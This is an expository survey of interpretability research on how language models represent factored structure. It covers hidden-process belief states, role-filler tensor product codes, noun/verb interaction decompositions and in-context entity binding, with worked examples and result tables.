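The factored code keeps all the information in the joint code if the two hidden states are independent given the tokens so far. Adding the first two products gives p, and adding the first and third gives q, so a linear map turns the joint code into the factored code. Under independence, the products can be recomputed from p and q. Suppose instead that an observer knows the processes are either both in state 1 or both in state 2, with equal odds. Then p and q are both 0.5, as they would be if all four combinations were equally likely, so the factored code loses the fact that one process's state predicts the other's.

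Shai and colleagues use the term "conditional independence" for the condition under which a factored code is lossless. The processes may influence one another, but each token's effect on the hidden states must split into a separate operation for each process. Beliefs about different processes then stay independent if they start out independent.

### The dimensions a trained transformer uses

The main model has four layers and 120-dimensional activations, and it trains on sequences of eight tokens. Linear regression from its activations recovers all five belief states accurately. This doesn't show whether the model uses the joint or the factored code, because the belief states are linear functions of each.

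Shai and colleagues count how many principal components are needed to explain 95% of the variance in the activations. The count starts at about 100 in the untrained network, drops below 10 early in training, and settles at 11. A factored code needs 10 dimensions, while a joint code needs about 135. A model of width 120 has no room for the joint code, but models of width 480, which do, also converged to the factored form, as did models trained on longer sequences.

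To find each process's subspace, the researchers vary that process's symbols while holding the other four sequences fixed. They subtract the average activation for each fixed setting, pool the results over many settings, and take the principal components. The five subspaces have 14 dimensions in total, and the data pooled across all five processes have 12, so the subspaces share few directions. If the encoding of one process depended strongly on the others, the same change in that process would move the activation in different directions in different settings, and its pooled data would spread over many dimensions. No process needs more than about four.

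The separation starts in the embedding table, which has about 12 significant dimensions. This is the number expected if each embedding is a sum of five vectors, one for each hidden symbol, because a symbol with three possible values contributes two dimensions and one with four contributes three. Changing one hidden symbol therefore shifts the embedding by nearly the same vector regardless of the other four, as changing "king" to "queen" would in a perfectly factored word embedding.

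The output format partly explains this result. When the processes are independent, a token's probability is the product of five symbol probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum of five terms. A transformer's scores are log probabilities up to a constant, so the last activation only has to supply five separate sets of scores, or 12 numbers in all. The main measurements come from the output of the last layer, where the output format favors factoring most strongly. They are therefore weaker evidence of a general preference for factoring than the gap between 11 and 135 suggests.

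A 95% threshold can also leave out a useful interaction component. In the four-word example, setting g to 0.32 puts 5% of the variation into the interaction. That is enough to read out the XOR grouping with 74% accuracy, so a count of 11 dimensions does not rule out some flexible readout.

### Dependent factors

Two more experiments make the processes dependent. In one, the processes form a chain, and the symbol each process emits sets the transition probabilities of the next. The token still determines all five symbols, so the beliefs remain conditionally independent and the factored code is still lossless. The trained model again needed about 10 dimensions.

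The other experiment breaks conditional independence by replacing each token with a random one with probability ε. Suppose a token suggests that two processes are both in state 1. Both beliefs should change only if the token is real. Evidence that the first process is in state 1 makes the token more likely to be real, which makes the second process more likely to be in state 1. The beliefs about the two processes are therefore correlated, and the factored code discards this correlation.

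Shai and colleagues trained models at noise levels ε from 0.001 to 0.5. At every level, the activations collapsed to about 10 dimensions within hundreds of training steps. They stayed close to the factored form for ε up to 0.05. With more noise, they later expanded and the predictions improved, but even at ε = 0.5 the final distribution of variance looked more like a factored code than a joint one.

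The researchers interpret the early collapse as a preference for factoring, since the models adopt the factored code even where it predicts less well. The collapse could also occur because training picks up the largest gains first, as it does in simple linear networks. The separate beliefs account for most of what can be predicted, and the correlations add a smaller correction. Both explanations predict that factored structure appears early, but under the second there is no reason to expect a model to keep a lossy code once it has trained for long enough.

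Recurrent networks, which process a sequence one token at a time without attention, showed a weaker version of the same pattern. A small network needed 10 dimensions, but one of width 64 needed about 16.

### The factored world hypothesis in larger models

Shai and colleagues propose the factored world hypothesis, which holds that transformers are biased towards representing the parts of their world in perpendicular, low-dimensional subspaces, even when a higher-dimensional code would be more faithful. They expect the pressure to factor to be extreme in frontier models. Twenty variables with three states each would need about 3.5 billion dimensions in a joint code but only 40 in a factored one.

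The arithmetic rules out a complete joint code, but a large model could still keep the few interactions that matter most for prediction. This would be a many-dimensional version of the distorted square. The small experiments provide little evidence of how common it is.

There is good evidence that large models track belief states. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gave six open models sequences of 20,000 letters generated by hidden Markov models. Across 40 processes, linear regression at the best layer explained between 83% and 99% of the variance in the belief states, but almost none when the belief states were shuffled. Replacing the belief component of the last ten activations with one from a different sequence moved the models' predictions towards those the new belief implied. Substituting a random belief did not have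 this effect. The replacement worked best in the last third of the layers.

In the five-process study, each belief state corresponds one to one with the probabilities of the next symbol, so a model that stored only those probabilities would pass the same tests. To test for this, Balcells and colleagues designed some processes in which different beliefs can give the same next-symbol probabilities. For most of these, the activations carried more information about the belief than the probabilities alone could supply. But each prompt contained a single process, so their study doesn't test whether a large model keeps several beliefs in separate subspaces.

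*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) uses training text that is closer to ordinary language. A language model wrote the text while an added vector pushed its activations in one of eight directions, and the active direction changed according to a Markov chain arranged in a ring. A transformer with 110 million parameters, trained only on this text, encoded the belief about the active direction with an R² (share of variance explained) of 0.49. A control model, trained on text in which the direction jumped at random instead of to a neighbour on the ring, reached 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the score therefore comes from recognizing the current direction, and a small part comes from knowing how the directions follow one another. The experiment again planted only one variable.

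In a large model trained on natural text, researchers have to search for factors without knowing what they are. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) groups the directions a sparse autoencoder learns and looks for triangles and tetrahedra in the activations each group reconstructs. On a small transformer trained on five merged processes with 432 tokens, the method found all five, with an average R² of 0.61. In Gemma-2-9B, it produced 13 candidates. For five of them, position within the shape predicted the next token better than any single direction did. This was true of none of the three random control groups.

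Only one of these five also scored high when Levinson steered the model with it. This candidate seems to represent grammatical person and scored 0.419, against 0.358 for the best control. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary, and the margin over the control is too small to support a stronger claim.

### Sums of roles and fillers

The five processes never exchange values, so a sum of five parts is enough to describe them. In language, the same word can appear in different positions. If a sentence's representation were the sum of its word vectors, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same representation. Giving every word a separate vector for each position would distinguish the two sentences, but McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) consider this implausible in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* because it needs a very large vocabulary of concepts.

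One proposal is that networks match words to their roles using tensor products, a scheme the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky introduced in 1990. Each word (the filler) and each role, such as subject or object, has its own vector. Multiplying every entry of the filler vector by every entry of the role vector gives a table of numbers for the pair. The representation is the sum of these tables, passed through a linear map. The same matching problem arises when a model has to link entities in a prompt to their attributes.

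Let "cats" be the vector (1, 2), "dogs" (3, 1), the subject role (1, 0) and the object role (0, 1). Leaving out the verb, the table for "cats chase dogs" has (1, 2) in its first column and (3, 1) in its second. Reversing the sentence swaps the columns, whereas adding the two word vectors gives (4, 3) for either order. Multiplying the table by the subject role vector returns the vector of the word in the subject role, and a similar readout exists whenever the role vectors are linearly independent.

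If the role vectors are perpendicular, this is a factored code with a subspace for each role. Before the final linear map, changing the subject from "doctor" to "lawyer" gives the same offset whatever the object is. Making the same change to the object gives an offset perpendicular to the first, because the cosine between the two offsets equals the cosine between the two role vectors. A parallelism score would be 1 if the noun were the subject in both contexts and the objects differed, and 0 if the noun were the subject in one context and the object in the other.

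McCoy and colleagues tested the idea on small networks that copy, reverse or interleave lists of letters. They fitted the tensor product formula to the network's internal encoding, fed the formula's output to the rest of the network, and measured how often the answer was still right. When the roles gave each letter's position from both ends of the list, average accuracy was at least 97% for each of the 12 combinations of task and architecture. A plain sum of letter vectors did badly on these tasks but fitted well when the networks had to sort the letters alphabetically, because the original order doesn't matter for sorting.

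*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* applies the formula to sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", with 77 possible nouns and five verbs. A joint code for these sentences would need 29,644 dimensions, while a sum of one part per role needs 156. The formula explained 90 to 94% of the variance in three sentence-embedding models, but only 64 to 74% in the activations of Qwen3-8B, OLMo-2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B, taken from the last layer at the final full stop.

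Only the subject, verb and object vary in these sentences, so anything that a sum of three parts, one for each, can't reproduce comes from interactions between them or from errors in the fit. Up to about a third of the variance in the language models' activations may therefore be specific to particular combinations of subject, verb and object. Unusually large coordinates could make this estimate too high or too low, because R² gives them the most weight.

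The fit does not show that a noun uses the same vector as subject and as object. Each filler vector had at least 128 entries for only 82 words, so the linear map could assign an arbitrary vector to every pair of word and role. A better test is to leave some pairs out of the fitting data. When seven nouns never appeared there as subjects and seven others never appeared as objects, the formula still explained 95% of the variance in sentences with those pairs, compared with 97% in other new sentences. If each pair had a separate vector, the formula would have had no information about the missing pairs. This test covered only the embedding models.

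McCoy and colleagues also edited the activations of a language model given the sentence "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", moving "clever" from the subject's role to the object's. The model then behaved as if it had been given "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". But the researchers choose the roles in advance, and a good fit does not show that the network uses exactly those roles. For example, if a network numbers letters only from the left, a formula that counts from both ends would fit it as well as one that counts only from the left.

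## Words used as both noun and verb

The English words "walk" and "run" can each be a noun or a verb, so crossing the two words with the two grammatical classes gives a four-condition design. The model receives the same token for "walk" in either class, so any difference between the two activations comes from the preceding text. Houghton and colleagues used such words to measure how much of an activation depends on the word, how much on its class, and how much only on the combination. This is the most direct test on ordinary text of whether abstract and combination-specific codes coexist.

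A model's predictions can be misleading about whether it has learned abstract classes of words, which is a reason to measure its activations. In *Exemplars in Disguise*, Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026) simulated learners that only memorize. Each learner estimates which words follow a verb using only that verb's own examples. In GPT-2, classes of verbs became distinguishable before the individual verbs within a class did, and earlier work had taken this as a sign of abstraction. A noise-free memorizer passed the same test in 85% of runs, although it had no classes.

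### Splitting an activation into three parts

The decomposition is the subtraction of averages already described for "walk". Written out for the average activation M[i, c] of word i in class c, it is

M[i, c] = μ + α(i) + β(c) + γ(i, c)

where μ is the grand mean, α(i) the effect of the word, or item, β(c) the class effect, and γ(i, c) the interaction. Here are invented activations with three coordinates:

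| | Noun | Verb | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| walk | (13, 7, 5) | (13, 1, 1) | (13, 4, 3) |
| run | (1, 5, 1) | (1, 3, 5) | (1, 4, 3) |
| Average | (7, 6, 3) | (7, 2, 3) | (7, 4, 3) |

Subtracting the grand mean from the average for "walk" gives an item effect of (6, 0, 0), and doing the same for nouns gives a class effect of (0, 2, 0). Adding both to the grand mean predicts (13, 6, 3) for "walk" as a noun. The actual value is (13, 7, 5), so the interaction is (0, 1, 2). The squared lengths of the item effect, class effect and interaction are 36, 4 and 5, or 0.80, 0.09 and 0.11 of the total.

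The interaction corresponds to nonlinear mixed selectivity in neurons. Taylor and Xu (2024), in *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category*, found this selectivity in brain scans of 13 people who looked at the same pictures while doing two different tasks. In some visual areas, changing the task only rotated or shifted the arrangement of object categories, preserving their relative similarities. A large interaction therefore needn't mean that a model changes how similar words are to one another when they are used as verbs.

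### From shares to parallel offsets

The shares also determine how parallel the noun-verb offsets are. With two classes, the class vectors are b for nouns and −b for verbs, and the interaction vectors of word i are gᵢ for its noun use and −gᵢ for its verb use. The word's noun activation minus its verb activation is then 2(b + gᵢ), where 2b is shared by all words and 2gᵢ is the remainder for word i, as in the offset concentration score.

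If the interactions of different words are unrelated to one another and to b, the mean cosine is again the shared fraction of the squared length:

expected cosine ≈ ‖b‖² / (‖b‖² + ‖g‖²) = class share / (class share + interaction share)

A weaker assumption is enough for the average over all pairs of words. The interaction vectors sum to zero across words by construction, so their dot products with b cancel, and the average of gᵢ·gⱼ over pairs of different words is −‖g‖²/(n − 1) for n words. This correction is negligible for 78 words, but for two words it is as large as ‖g‖², because their interactions must be exact opposites. The offsets in the example, (0, 6, 4) and (0, 2, −4), therefore have a cosine of −0.12, while the same shares over 78 words would give about 0.44.

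The formula is exact only if all offsets have the same length, and individual pairs can lie far from the average. "Walk", "run" and "ride" might well change in similar ways when used as nouns, since each noun names an outing.

### Separating the interaction from noise

The interaction is what remains after subtracting the other parts, so it also includes errors. A word's average over 18 uses still partly reflects those particular sentences, and squaring makes errors of either sign add to the interaction's measured size. In the largest model, sentence context accounts for about 70% of the variation between tokens in the subject and object comparison. Averaging over about 17 uses reduces this to about 4 percentage points, half of which goes into the interaction. An interaction that is really 2.8% of the variation would therefore look like 4.8%.

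Houghton and colleagues avoid this by dividing each word's uses into two halves and running the decomposition on each. They then use the dot product of the two estimates of a component as its squared length. If the estimates are γ + e₁ and γ + e₂, with independent errors, the expected dot product is ‖γ‖², because the terms with errors average to zero. Neuroscientists use the same correction for distances between brain responses, as *Statistical inference on representational geometries* explains. Because the result is not biased upwards, it can be slightly negative when the true component is zero.

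The researchers repeat the split 200 times and count a component as present if the resulting interval excludes zero. On artificial data with a known interaction share of 0.100, the median estimate was 0.1007. Raising the scatter between contexts to fifty times the variance between words and classes hardly changed the estimate.

### Shares in six models

The text came from six collections of English sentences with hand-checked grammar, totaling about 706,000 words. Houghton and colleagues kept every word form that occurred at least ten times in each class. This gave 78 forms for comparing nouns with verbs and 49 nouns for comparing subjects with objects. They treated "walk" and "walking" as separate items because pooling them would have mixed different tokens into one average.

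They ran the sentences through three sizes of Pythia, a model family trained on about 300 billion tokens of mixed text, and three sizes of OPT-BabyLM, trained on 100 million words of the kind of language children encounter. The shares below come from the last layer's standardized activations, and the final column gives the expected cosine calculated with the formula.

| Comparison | Model | Item | Class | Interaction | Expected cosine |
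|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun/verb | BabyLM 125M | 0.832 | 0.069 | 0.099 | 0.41 |
| Noun/verb | BabyLM 350M | 0.810 | 0.064 | 0.126 | 0.34 |
| Noun/verb | BabyLM 1.3B | 0.843 | 0.049 | 0.108 | 0.31 |
| Noun/verb | Pythia 160M | 0.688 | 0.077 | 0.235 | 0.25 |
| Noun/verb | Pythia 410M | 0.656 | 0.095 | 0.248 | 0.28 |
| Noun/verb | Pythia 1.4B | 0.670 | 0.084 | 0.246 | 0.25 |
| Subject/object | BabyLM 125M | 0.903 | 0.050 | 0.047 | 0.52 |
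| Subject/object | BabyLM 350M | 0.890 | 0.050 | 0.060 | 0.45 |
| Subject/object | BabyLM 1.3B | 0.894 | 0.039 | 0.067 | 0.37 |
| Subject/object | Pythia 160M | 0.828 | 0.078 | 0.094 | 0.45 |
| Subject/object | Pythia 410M | 0.838 | 0.074 | 0.088 | 0.46 |
| Subject/object | Pythia 1.4B | 0.828 | 0.078 | 0.094 | 0.45 |

The formula is valid only if the shares count the class effect once for every word. Houghton and colleagues describe a share as a component's squared length summed over its vectors, which is ambiguous because there are 156 interaction vectors but only two class vectors. They also report how much of the variation between individual tokens each component explains. In Pythia 1.4B, the figures for noun and verb are 18.8%, 2.4% and 6.8%. Dividing these by their sum gives 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24, the same as the shares in the table, so the shares do count the class effect once per word.

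The word itself accounts for most of the structure in every model. The interaction between word and class (noun or verb) is larger than the class effect in every model, and about three times as large in Pythia. The noun-verb offsets should therefore have cosines of 0.25 to 0.41, roughly the level of inflection in word2vec. They share a direction, but the part that differs between words is larger.

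As with analogies, averaging over many words improves the prediction of a new word's noun-to-verb offset, up to a limit. In Pythia 1.4B, the expected cosine with the new word's offset is 0.25 for the offset of one other word and 0.50 for the average offset of 77 others. Averaging over more words would barely raise the cosine, because the remaining part of the new word's offset is specific to that word.

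Both the class effect and the interaction grow with depth. At the embedding layer, the interaction share is below 0.01 in every model, as expected when the two uses of "walk" start from the same vector. The models build this combination-specific part as they process the context.

Model size seems to matter less than model family. The interaction for nouns and verbs is similar at all three sizes within each family, and about twice as large in the Pythia models as in the BabyLM models. Pythia was trained on a hundred times as many tokens, so the difference would fit some linguists' view that speakers store frequent combinations whole. But the families also differ in architecture and in the kind of training text, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the amount of data.

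### Raw activations and output scores

Skipping the division by standard deviations changes little in the BabyLM models. In Pythia 1.4B, it leaves the interaction for nouns and verbs almost unchanged (0.238 instead of 0.242) but raises the class share from 0.086 to 0.124 and the expected cosine from 0.26 to 0.34. A few large coordinates evidently account for part of the difference between nouns and verbs, and they make the offsets look more parallel on raw activations.

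Passing the activations through the unembedding has a similar effect. In the resulting next-word scores, the class share for nouns and verbs is larger in all six models, and the expected cosines range from 0.32 to 0.57. The interaction's share changes by at most 0.045, so the interaction is also present in the scores.

In *Compositional Structures in Neural Embeddings and Interaction Decompositions*, Trager, Achille and colleagues (2024) prove when a model needs an interaction between word and class in its last activation. The interaction can be absent from the next-word scores only if the odds of any next word against any other are a factor for the word times a factor for the class. Suppose that using a word as a noun rather than a verb multiplies the odds of "of" against "away" by 20 for most words, but by 200 for "run", because of phrases like "a run of bad luck". A sum of a word part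 and a class part cannot produce both increases. Some of the interaction at the last layer therefore comes from how English works, and a model without it would predict worse.

### The directions of the three parts

Houghton and colleagues also asked whether the components lie in separate directions. They measure the overlap between two components by projecting one onto the subspace spanned by the other and calculating the fraction of its squared length that remains. They then compare this fraction with the result for random subspaces. In the small example, the item and class effects span the first two coordinates, so the interaction (0, 1, 2) keeps 1/5 of its squared length there, compared with 2/3 expected by chance in three dimensions. In Pythia 1.4B, which has 2,048 dimensions, an overlap of 0.21 is about ten times chance.

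The item and class effects are nearly perpendicular. Projecting out the class direction removes less than 1% of the item effect in every model, although this overlap is still 4 to 13 times chance. The interaction overlaps much more with them. Between 11% and 24% of its squared length lies in their joint span for nouns and verbs, and between 7% and 18% for subjects and objects, which is 3.5 to 11 times chance.

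If an interaction lies partly along the class direction, some words move further than others along that shared axis. In the example, the second coordinate differs by 6 between noun and verb for "walk" but only by 2 for "run". Still, at least three quarters of the interaction lies outside both other components.

The researchers conclude that the parts become less separate as models get wider. That is true when overlap is measured as a multiple of chance, but the overlap expected by chance falls with width. The interaction's raw overlap for nouns and verbs fell from 0.178 in the smallest BabyLM model to 0.106 in the largest, and it also fell slightly in Pythia.

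To see what the interaction contains, they removed the shared class direction from every token and trained a separate probe for each word to distinguish its noun and verb uses. Accuracy on held-out uses was 0.94 in Pythia 1.4B and 0.90 in BabyLM 1.3B. For subjects and objects it was 0.84 and 0.80, and with shuffled labels it stayed near 0.50. With only two classes, a word's two interaction vectors are opposites, so any reliable interaction separates the classes. The accuracies also show that this separation is large compared with the scatter between sentences.

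Once the shared direction is removed, the offsets of different words have an average cosine of about zero, so a probe that works on "walk" should on average perform at chance on "run". The activations therefore encode the noun-verb distinction twice, in a form shared by all words and in a form specific to each word.

### Meaning, context and nonlinearity

A word's noun and verb uses can differ for reasons that have little to do with grammar. In *Word class flexibility*, Li, Thomas and colleagues (2020) had people write a noun sentence and a verb sentence for each of 138 English words and rate how similar the two meanings were, from 0 to 2. "Work" scored 2 and "ring" scored 0, since a ring on a finger has nothing to do with ringing a bell. Distances between BERT's average noun and verb activations tracked these ratings better than static embeddings did. The class effect is the same for every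 word, so these differences in meaning belong mostly to the interaction between word and class. Some of the apparent code for combinations of word and class therefore comes from unrelated words that share a spelling.

Comparing subjects with objects is cleaner, because a noun normally means the same thing in both positions. The interaction is still present, but at most about half as large as for nouns and verbs. In five of the six models it is larger than the class effect.

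Nearby words are another possible source of the interaction, if "walk" as a noun tends to follow different phrases from "run" as a noun. Houghton and colleagues trained a linear map to predict a token's activation from that of the token before it, using only words outside the study, and then applied it to the study's words. Its predictions matched 8 to 21% of the actual interaction at the last layer, and a nonlinear version explained hardly any more. Most of the interaction depends on the word itself, though in the BabyLM models the context explained up to 44% a quarter of the way through the layers.

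Networks can form an interaction even when the task doesn't require one. Houghton and colleagues trained small networks with one hidden layer on invented languages in which a word form, a class and a context each contribute to the scores of the next token. In some of these languages, the contributions simply added up. On these, networks with ReLU hidden units, which replace negative values with zero, had an interaction that differed reliably from zero in 45% of runs, compared with the 5% expected by chance. Linear networks can't form an interaction from additive inputs.

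A single ReLU unit can create interaction from a purely additive input. If the input is s + c, where s and c are each +1 or −1, the output is 2 when both are +1 and 0 in the other three cases. This equals 0.5 + 0.5s + 0.5c + 0.5sc, so interaction accounts for a third of the output's variation. Across a whole trained layer, the median interaction share was only 0.0056 at the largest width, compared with 0.10 to 0.25 for nouns and verbs in the language models. A transformer applies many nonlinear steps in a row, so its architecture could contribute more, but nothing in the experiment suggests that it explains most of the interaction.

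The width of the hidden layer had a larger influence. Narrow networks lost much of the interaction that the researchers had planted, and wide networks kept more of it. In these languages, an interaction between 60 word forms and four classes can need up to 177 dimensions, while the item effect needs 8 and the class effect needs 4. A narrow layer creates the same pressure towards factoring that Shai and colleagues describe, and this pressure weakens as the layer widens.

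### How far the results reach

The measurements cover one language, two grammatical distinctions and models of at most 1.4 billion parameters. They also describe averages, and none of the three components includes the 56% to 72% of variation between tokens that depends on the particular context. In Pythia 1.4B, the offset from a single noun use of one word to a single verb use, in unrelated sentences, would have an expected cosine of only about 0.05 with the same offset for another word.

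Evidence from larger models is less direct. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) probed 25 models with up to 8 billion parameters for inflection, such as singular versus plural. Linear probes classified the inflection of at least 90% of English words correctly at nearly every depth, while accuracy at identifying the word itself fell in later layers. The same probe weights were used for all words, which fits a shared class direction, but ordinary decoding can't measure how large the interaction between word and class is.

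*Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of decomposition in models of 3 to 24 billion parameters and also intervened on the parts. The prompts name two months, and the model has to apply the gap between them to a third. In Llama 3.1 8B, each pair of months had an interaction in the middle layers that followed the difference between the two. Deleting the interaction between the first two months at layer 15 cut accuracy sharply, but deleting either of the others barely mattered. From about layer 18, keeping only the average activation and the three-way interaction gave better answers than the intact model.

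An interaction can thus be regular and sizeable without affecting the answer, or the whole computation can depend on it. The month task can't be solved without combining the months, so it doesn't show how much a model relies on interactions when it reads ordinary sentences. Finding out would require deleting the interaction for "walk" as a verb, which Houghton and colleagues did not do.

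## Linking entities to their attributes in a prompt

A model can learn from its training text how "walk" behaves as a verb, but a prompt can also set up combinations that weren't in that text. A sum of word vectors can't distinguish "Alice lives in Paris, Bob lives in Rome" from the version with the cities swapped. Psychologists call the task of keeping each object's features with that object the binding problem.

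A language model could link names to cities by using a separate code for every pair, but there are too many pairs, so most research has looked for a factorized solution that needs fewer codes.

### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that a model gives each pair an abstract label, which they call a binding ID. The label is a vector that the model adds to the activations of both the entity (Alice) and the attribute (Paris). For pair number k, counting from 0,

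entity activation = f(entity) + b(k)

attribute activation = f′(attribute) + b′(k)

where f and f′ represent the words, and the label vectors b and b′ depend only on k. To answer a question about Bob, the model retrieves the attribute whose label matches Bob's.

Unlike tensor products of roles and fillers, these labels would not help if the model kept only one vector for the whole sentence. The sum of the four labelled activations is the same no matter who lives where, because every word and label vector occurs once in each sentence. The labels work because a transformer keeps a separate activation for every token and attention can compare them.

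Feng and Steinhardt tested the proposal mainly on LLaMA-30b, a 2023 model from Meta. In a typical prompt, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and the model has to name the city where one of them lives.

They first ran the model on a second prompt with other names and countries, then copied the activations of its first country over those of "France", changing nothing else. The model then gave the new country's capital for Alice, and its answer for Bob did not change. The new country was paired with a different name in the second prompt, so the model can't have matched it to Alice by her name. Something the two prompts had in common, such as a label for the first pair, must have linked Alice to the new country.

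The model could also link names to countries by their position in the text. LLaMA applies position information at each attention step instead of storing it in the activations, so researchers can change where a stored activation appears to be in the prompt. Feng and Steinhardt gradually shifted the positions of the two names until they had swapped. If the model matched names to countries by position, its answers would have reversed, but they hardly changed. Moving the countries had a slightly larger effect, which favoured whichever country came later, regardless of which person the question was about.

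The most direct test changes the labels. Nobody can observe b′(0) or b′(1) separately, but their difference is easy to estimate. Feng and Steinhardt averaged the activations of second countries over 500 samples and subtracted the average for first countries, which cancelled out the countries' own codes. Adding this difference to the first country's activations and subtracting it from the second's should switch their labels. They did the same for the names. The table shows how often the answers agreed with the original text.

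| Labels switched | Asked about first person | Asked about second person | Same test with random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% | – |
| Countries only | 0% | 3% | 98%, 100% |
| Names only | 0% | 1% | 98%, 100% |
| Both | 97% | 99% | 97%, 100% |

Switching the countries' labels gives Thailand the same label as Alice, so the model answers that she lives in Bangkok. Switching the names' labels as well restores the original matches. Random vectors of the same length have no effect.

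The switch also affected answers the model had to infer from the pairs. In a harder test with LLaMA-65b, the prompt added the favourite colour of whoever lived in each of several cities, and the model had to name Alice's favourite colour. Accuracy fell from 73–79% to 24–28% when one set of labels was switched, and recovered to 71–77% when both sets were.

### How far the labels transfer

Feng and Steinhardt also tested whether labels from one kind of sentence work in another. In prompts with three pairs, where chance was 33%, they removed the labels and added back the label differences from a different task.

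| Source of the labels | Accuracy on people and capitals |
|---|---|
| The same task | 88% |
| All names listed before all countries | 87% |
| People and fruits | 80% |
| Colours and shapes | 71% |
| People and one-sentence biographies | 47% |
| No labels added back | 30% |

As with CCGP, a vector estimated under one set of conditions works under others, though here the measure is the model's answers rather than a classifier's. The result for lists of names followed by lists of countries shows that a name and its country can have the same label even when they are in different clauses.

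The labels form a continuous space. In LLaMA-13b, Feng and Steinhardt erased the labels of two pairs and replaced them with combinations of the label differences from a three-pair prompt. Accuracy recovered whenever the two new labels were far enough apart, even if the model had produced neither label itself. When the labels were close together, accuracy was near 50%, as if both pairs had the same label.

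Averaging makes it hard to tell how factorized the underlying activations are. By the arithmetic of the offset concentration score, if only 5% of a typical offset's squared length were common to all words, the average of 500 offsets would still have a cosine of 0.98 with the common direction. So the success of the mean interventions shows that the common part is enough to control the answer, but the activations could still contain a large interaction between word and label, as long as the attention heads that match labels don't read it.

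In one multiple-choice task, a model clearly used a code for combinations of letter and option. Feng and Steinhardt gave Tulu-13b, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, options such as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive", followed by a film review to classify. They then copied activations from a prompt with the letters swapped. Copying only those at the ends of the option words almost completely switched the letters in the model's answers. The option words and their order were the same in both prompts, so a label for "first option" would have been the same too. The activations at the end of each option must therefore have contained its letter.

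### Labels and order

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found evidence that the label for a pair encodes its place in the order of pairs, rather than being an arbitrary tag. They used prompts with seven pairs, beginning for example "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M", and asked what one of the boxes contained. They then computed the principal components of the activations at the box's letter in the question, over 1,000 prompts. In the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, the boxes lined up along the first component in the order the text introduced them, whatever their letters.

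Moving the activation of the first box along this direction changed the answer, but it sometimes repeated or skipped an item. In this example, six successive steps changed the answer from "coffee" to "stone", "map", "map", "string", "watch" and "meat", skipping the coat between the map and the string. Dai and colleagues suggest this happens because each place in the order occupies a stretch of the line, so a fixed step can fall short of the next stretch or pass over it.

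The position test is consistent with this. Feng and Steinhardt moved the activations after the model had computed them, so any label derived from order was already in place. Their result shows that the model can match labels without relying on token positions, but the labels themselves may still depend on order, because in all their prompts pair k was also the k-th pair in the text.

Order also differs from token position. Beginning the prompt with "I will find out that" moves every box to a later position without changing the order of the boxes. Dai and colleagues used prompts of this kind to argue that the direction follows order rather than position.

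*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) describes how a model can use such an ordering code to retrieve information. The model places one copy of the code, the address, at the token that holds the information, and another copy, the pointer, at the token where the answer is needed. An attention head matches the pointer to the address and copies the information to the second token.

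A person can have more than one attribute, and a code for the order of people alone doesn't distinguish a birthplace from a current home. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, used texts such as "Sean, who hails from Phoenix, currently resides in Perm", followed by the same two kinds of facts about Jose. Each city has two indices, one for the person and one for the relation. In layer 15 of Llama 3 8B, a regression with two to five components predicted both indices almost perfectly from the city's activation. Plotted on the first two components, the cities formed a grid with people along one side and relations along the other.

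They also moved a city's activation to different points on this plane while asking the model about that person and relation. The city's score was highest in its own cell and fell smoothly with distance from that cell, so the model uses the plane for retrieval.

The grid extends the square from the four-word example to more rows and columns, so the code is factorized within this plane. But the regression finds only directions that predict the two indices, so a large interaction between person and relation could exist outside the plane without affecting the plot.

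When the researchers shuffled the attributes of the second and third people, each relation kept the index it had when the text introduced it with the first person, so the index doesn't simply follow word order. A regression fitted to the shuffled texts predicted the indices in the original ones with an R² of about 0.8, and the reverse worked too. Meaning also has an influence, since relations with similar meanings, such as hating one job and disliking another, had similar positions on the grid.

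A regression fitted to one topic, such as cities, worked less consistently on others. The researchers suggest that the grid is the same but shifted, like the slanted parallelogram whose probe failed until the French words were re-centred. Predictions did improve when they added the average difference between the two topics. But their formula computes a separate difference for each cell, which would align the cells' averages whatever the geometry. An improvement from a single shift for the whole grid would be better evidence that the two grids are parallel.

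### Prompts with many pairs

Most experiments that support retrieval by order alone used two or three pairs. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested lists of up to 20 groups in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and found that models combine three ways of retrieving an answer.

To distinguish them, they paired up prompts with the same words in different combinations. In one, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the other, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. They copied the last token's activation from the second prompt into the first, at the last layer before the model retrieves the answer. The new answer depends on what the activation contains:

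- If it encodes the place in the list, the answer is "jam", because Ann came second in her own prompt and jam comes second in this one. They call this the positional mechanism.
- If it encodes the name "Ann", the answer is "ale", which Ann loves in this prompt. This is the lexical mechanism.
- If it encodes a pointer to the word "pie", the answer is "pie". This is the reflexive mechanism.

An activation that already contained the answer would also produce "pie". To rule this out, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the second prompt so that Ann loved cod, which the first prompt didn't mention. The model did not answer "cod" when they copied the activation at that layer, but it did when they copied it one layer later. So the activation at the earlier layer held a pointer rather than the answer itself, and the first prompt contained nothing for it to point to.

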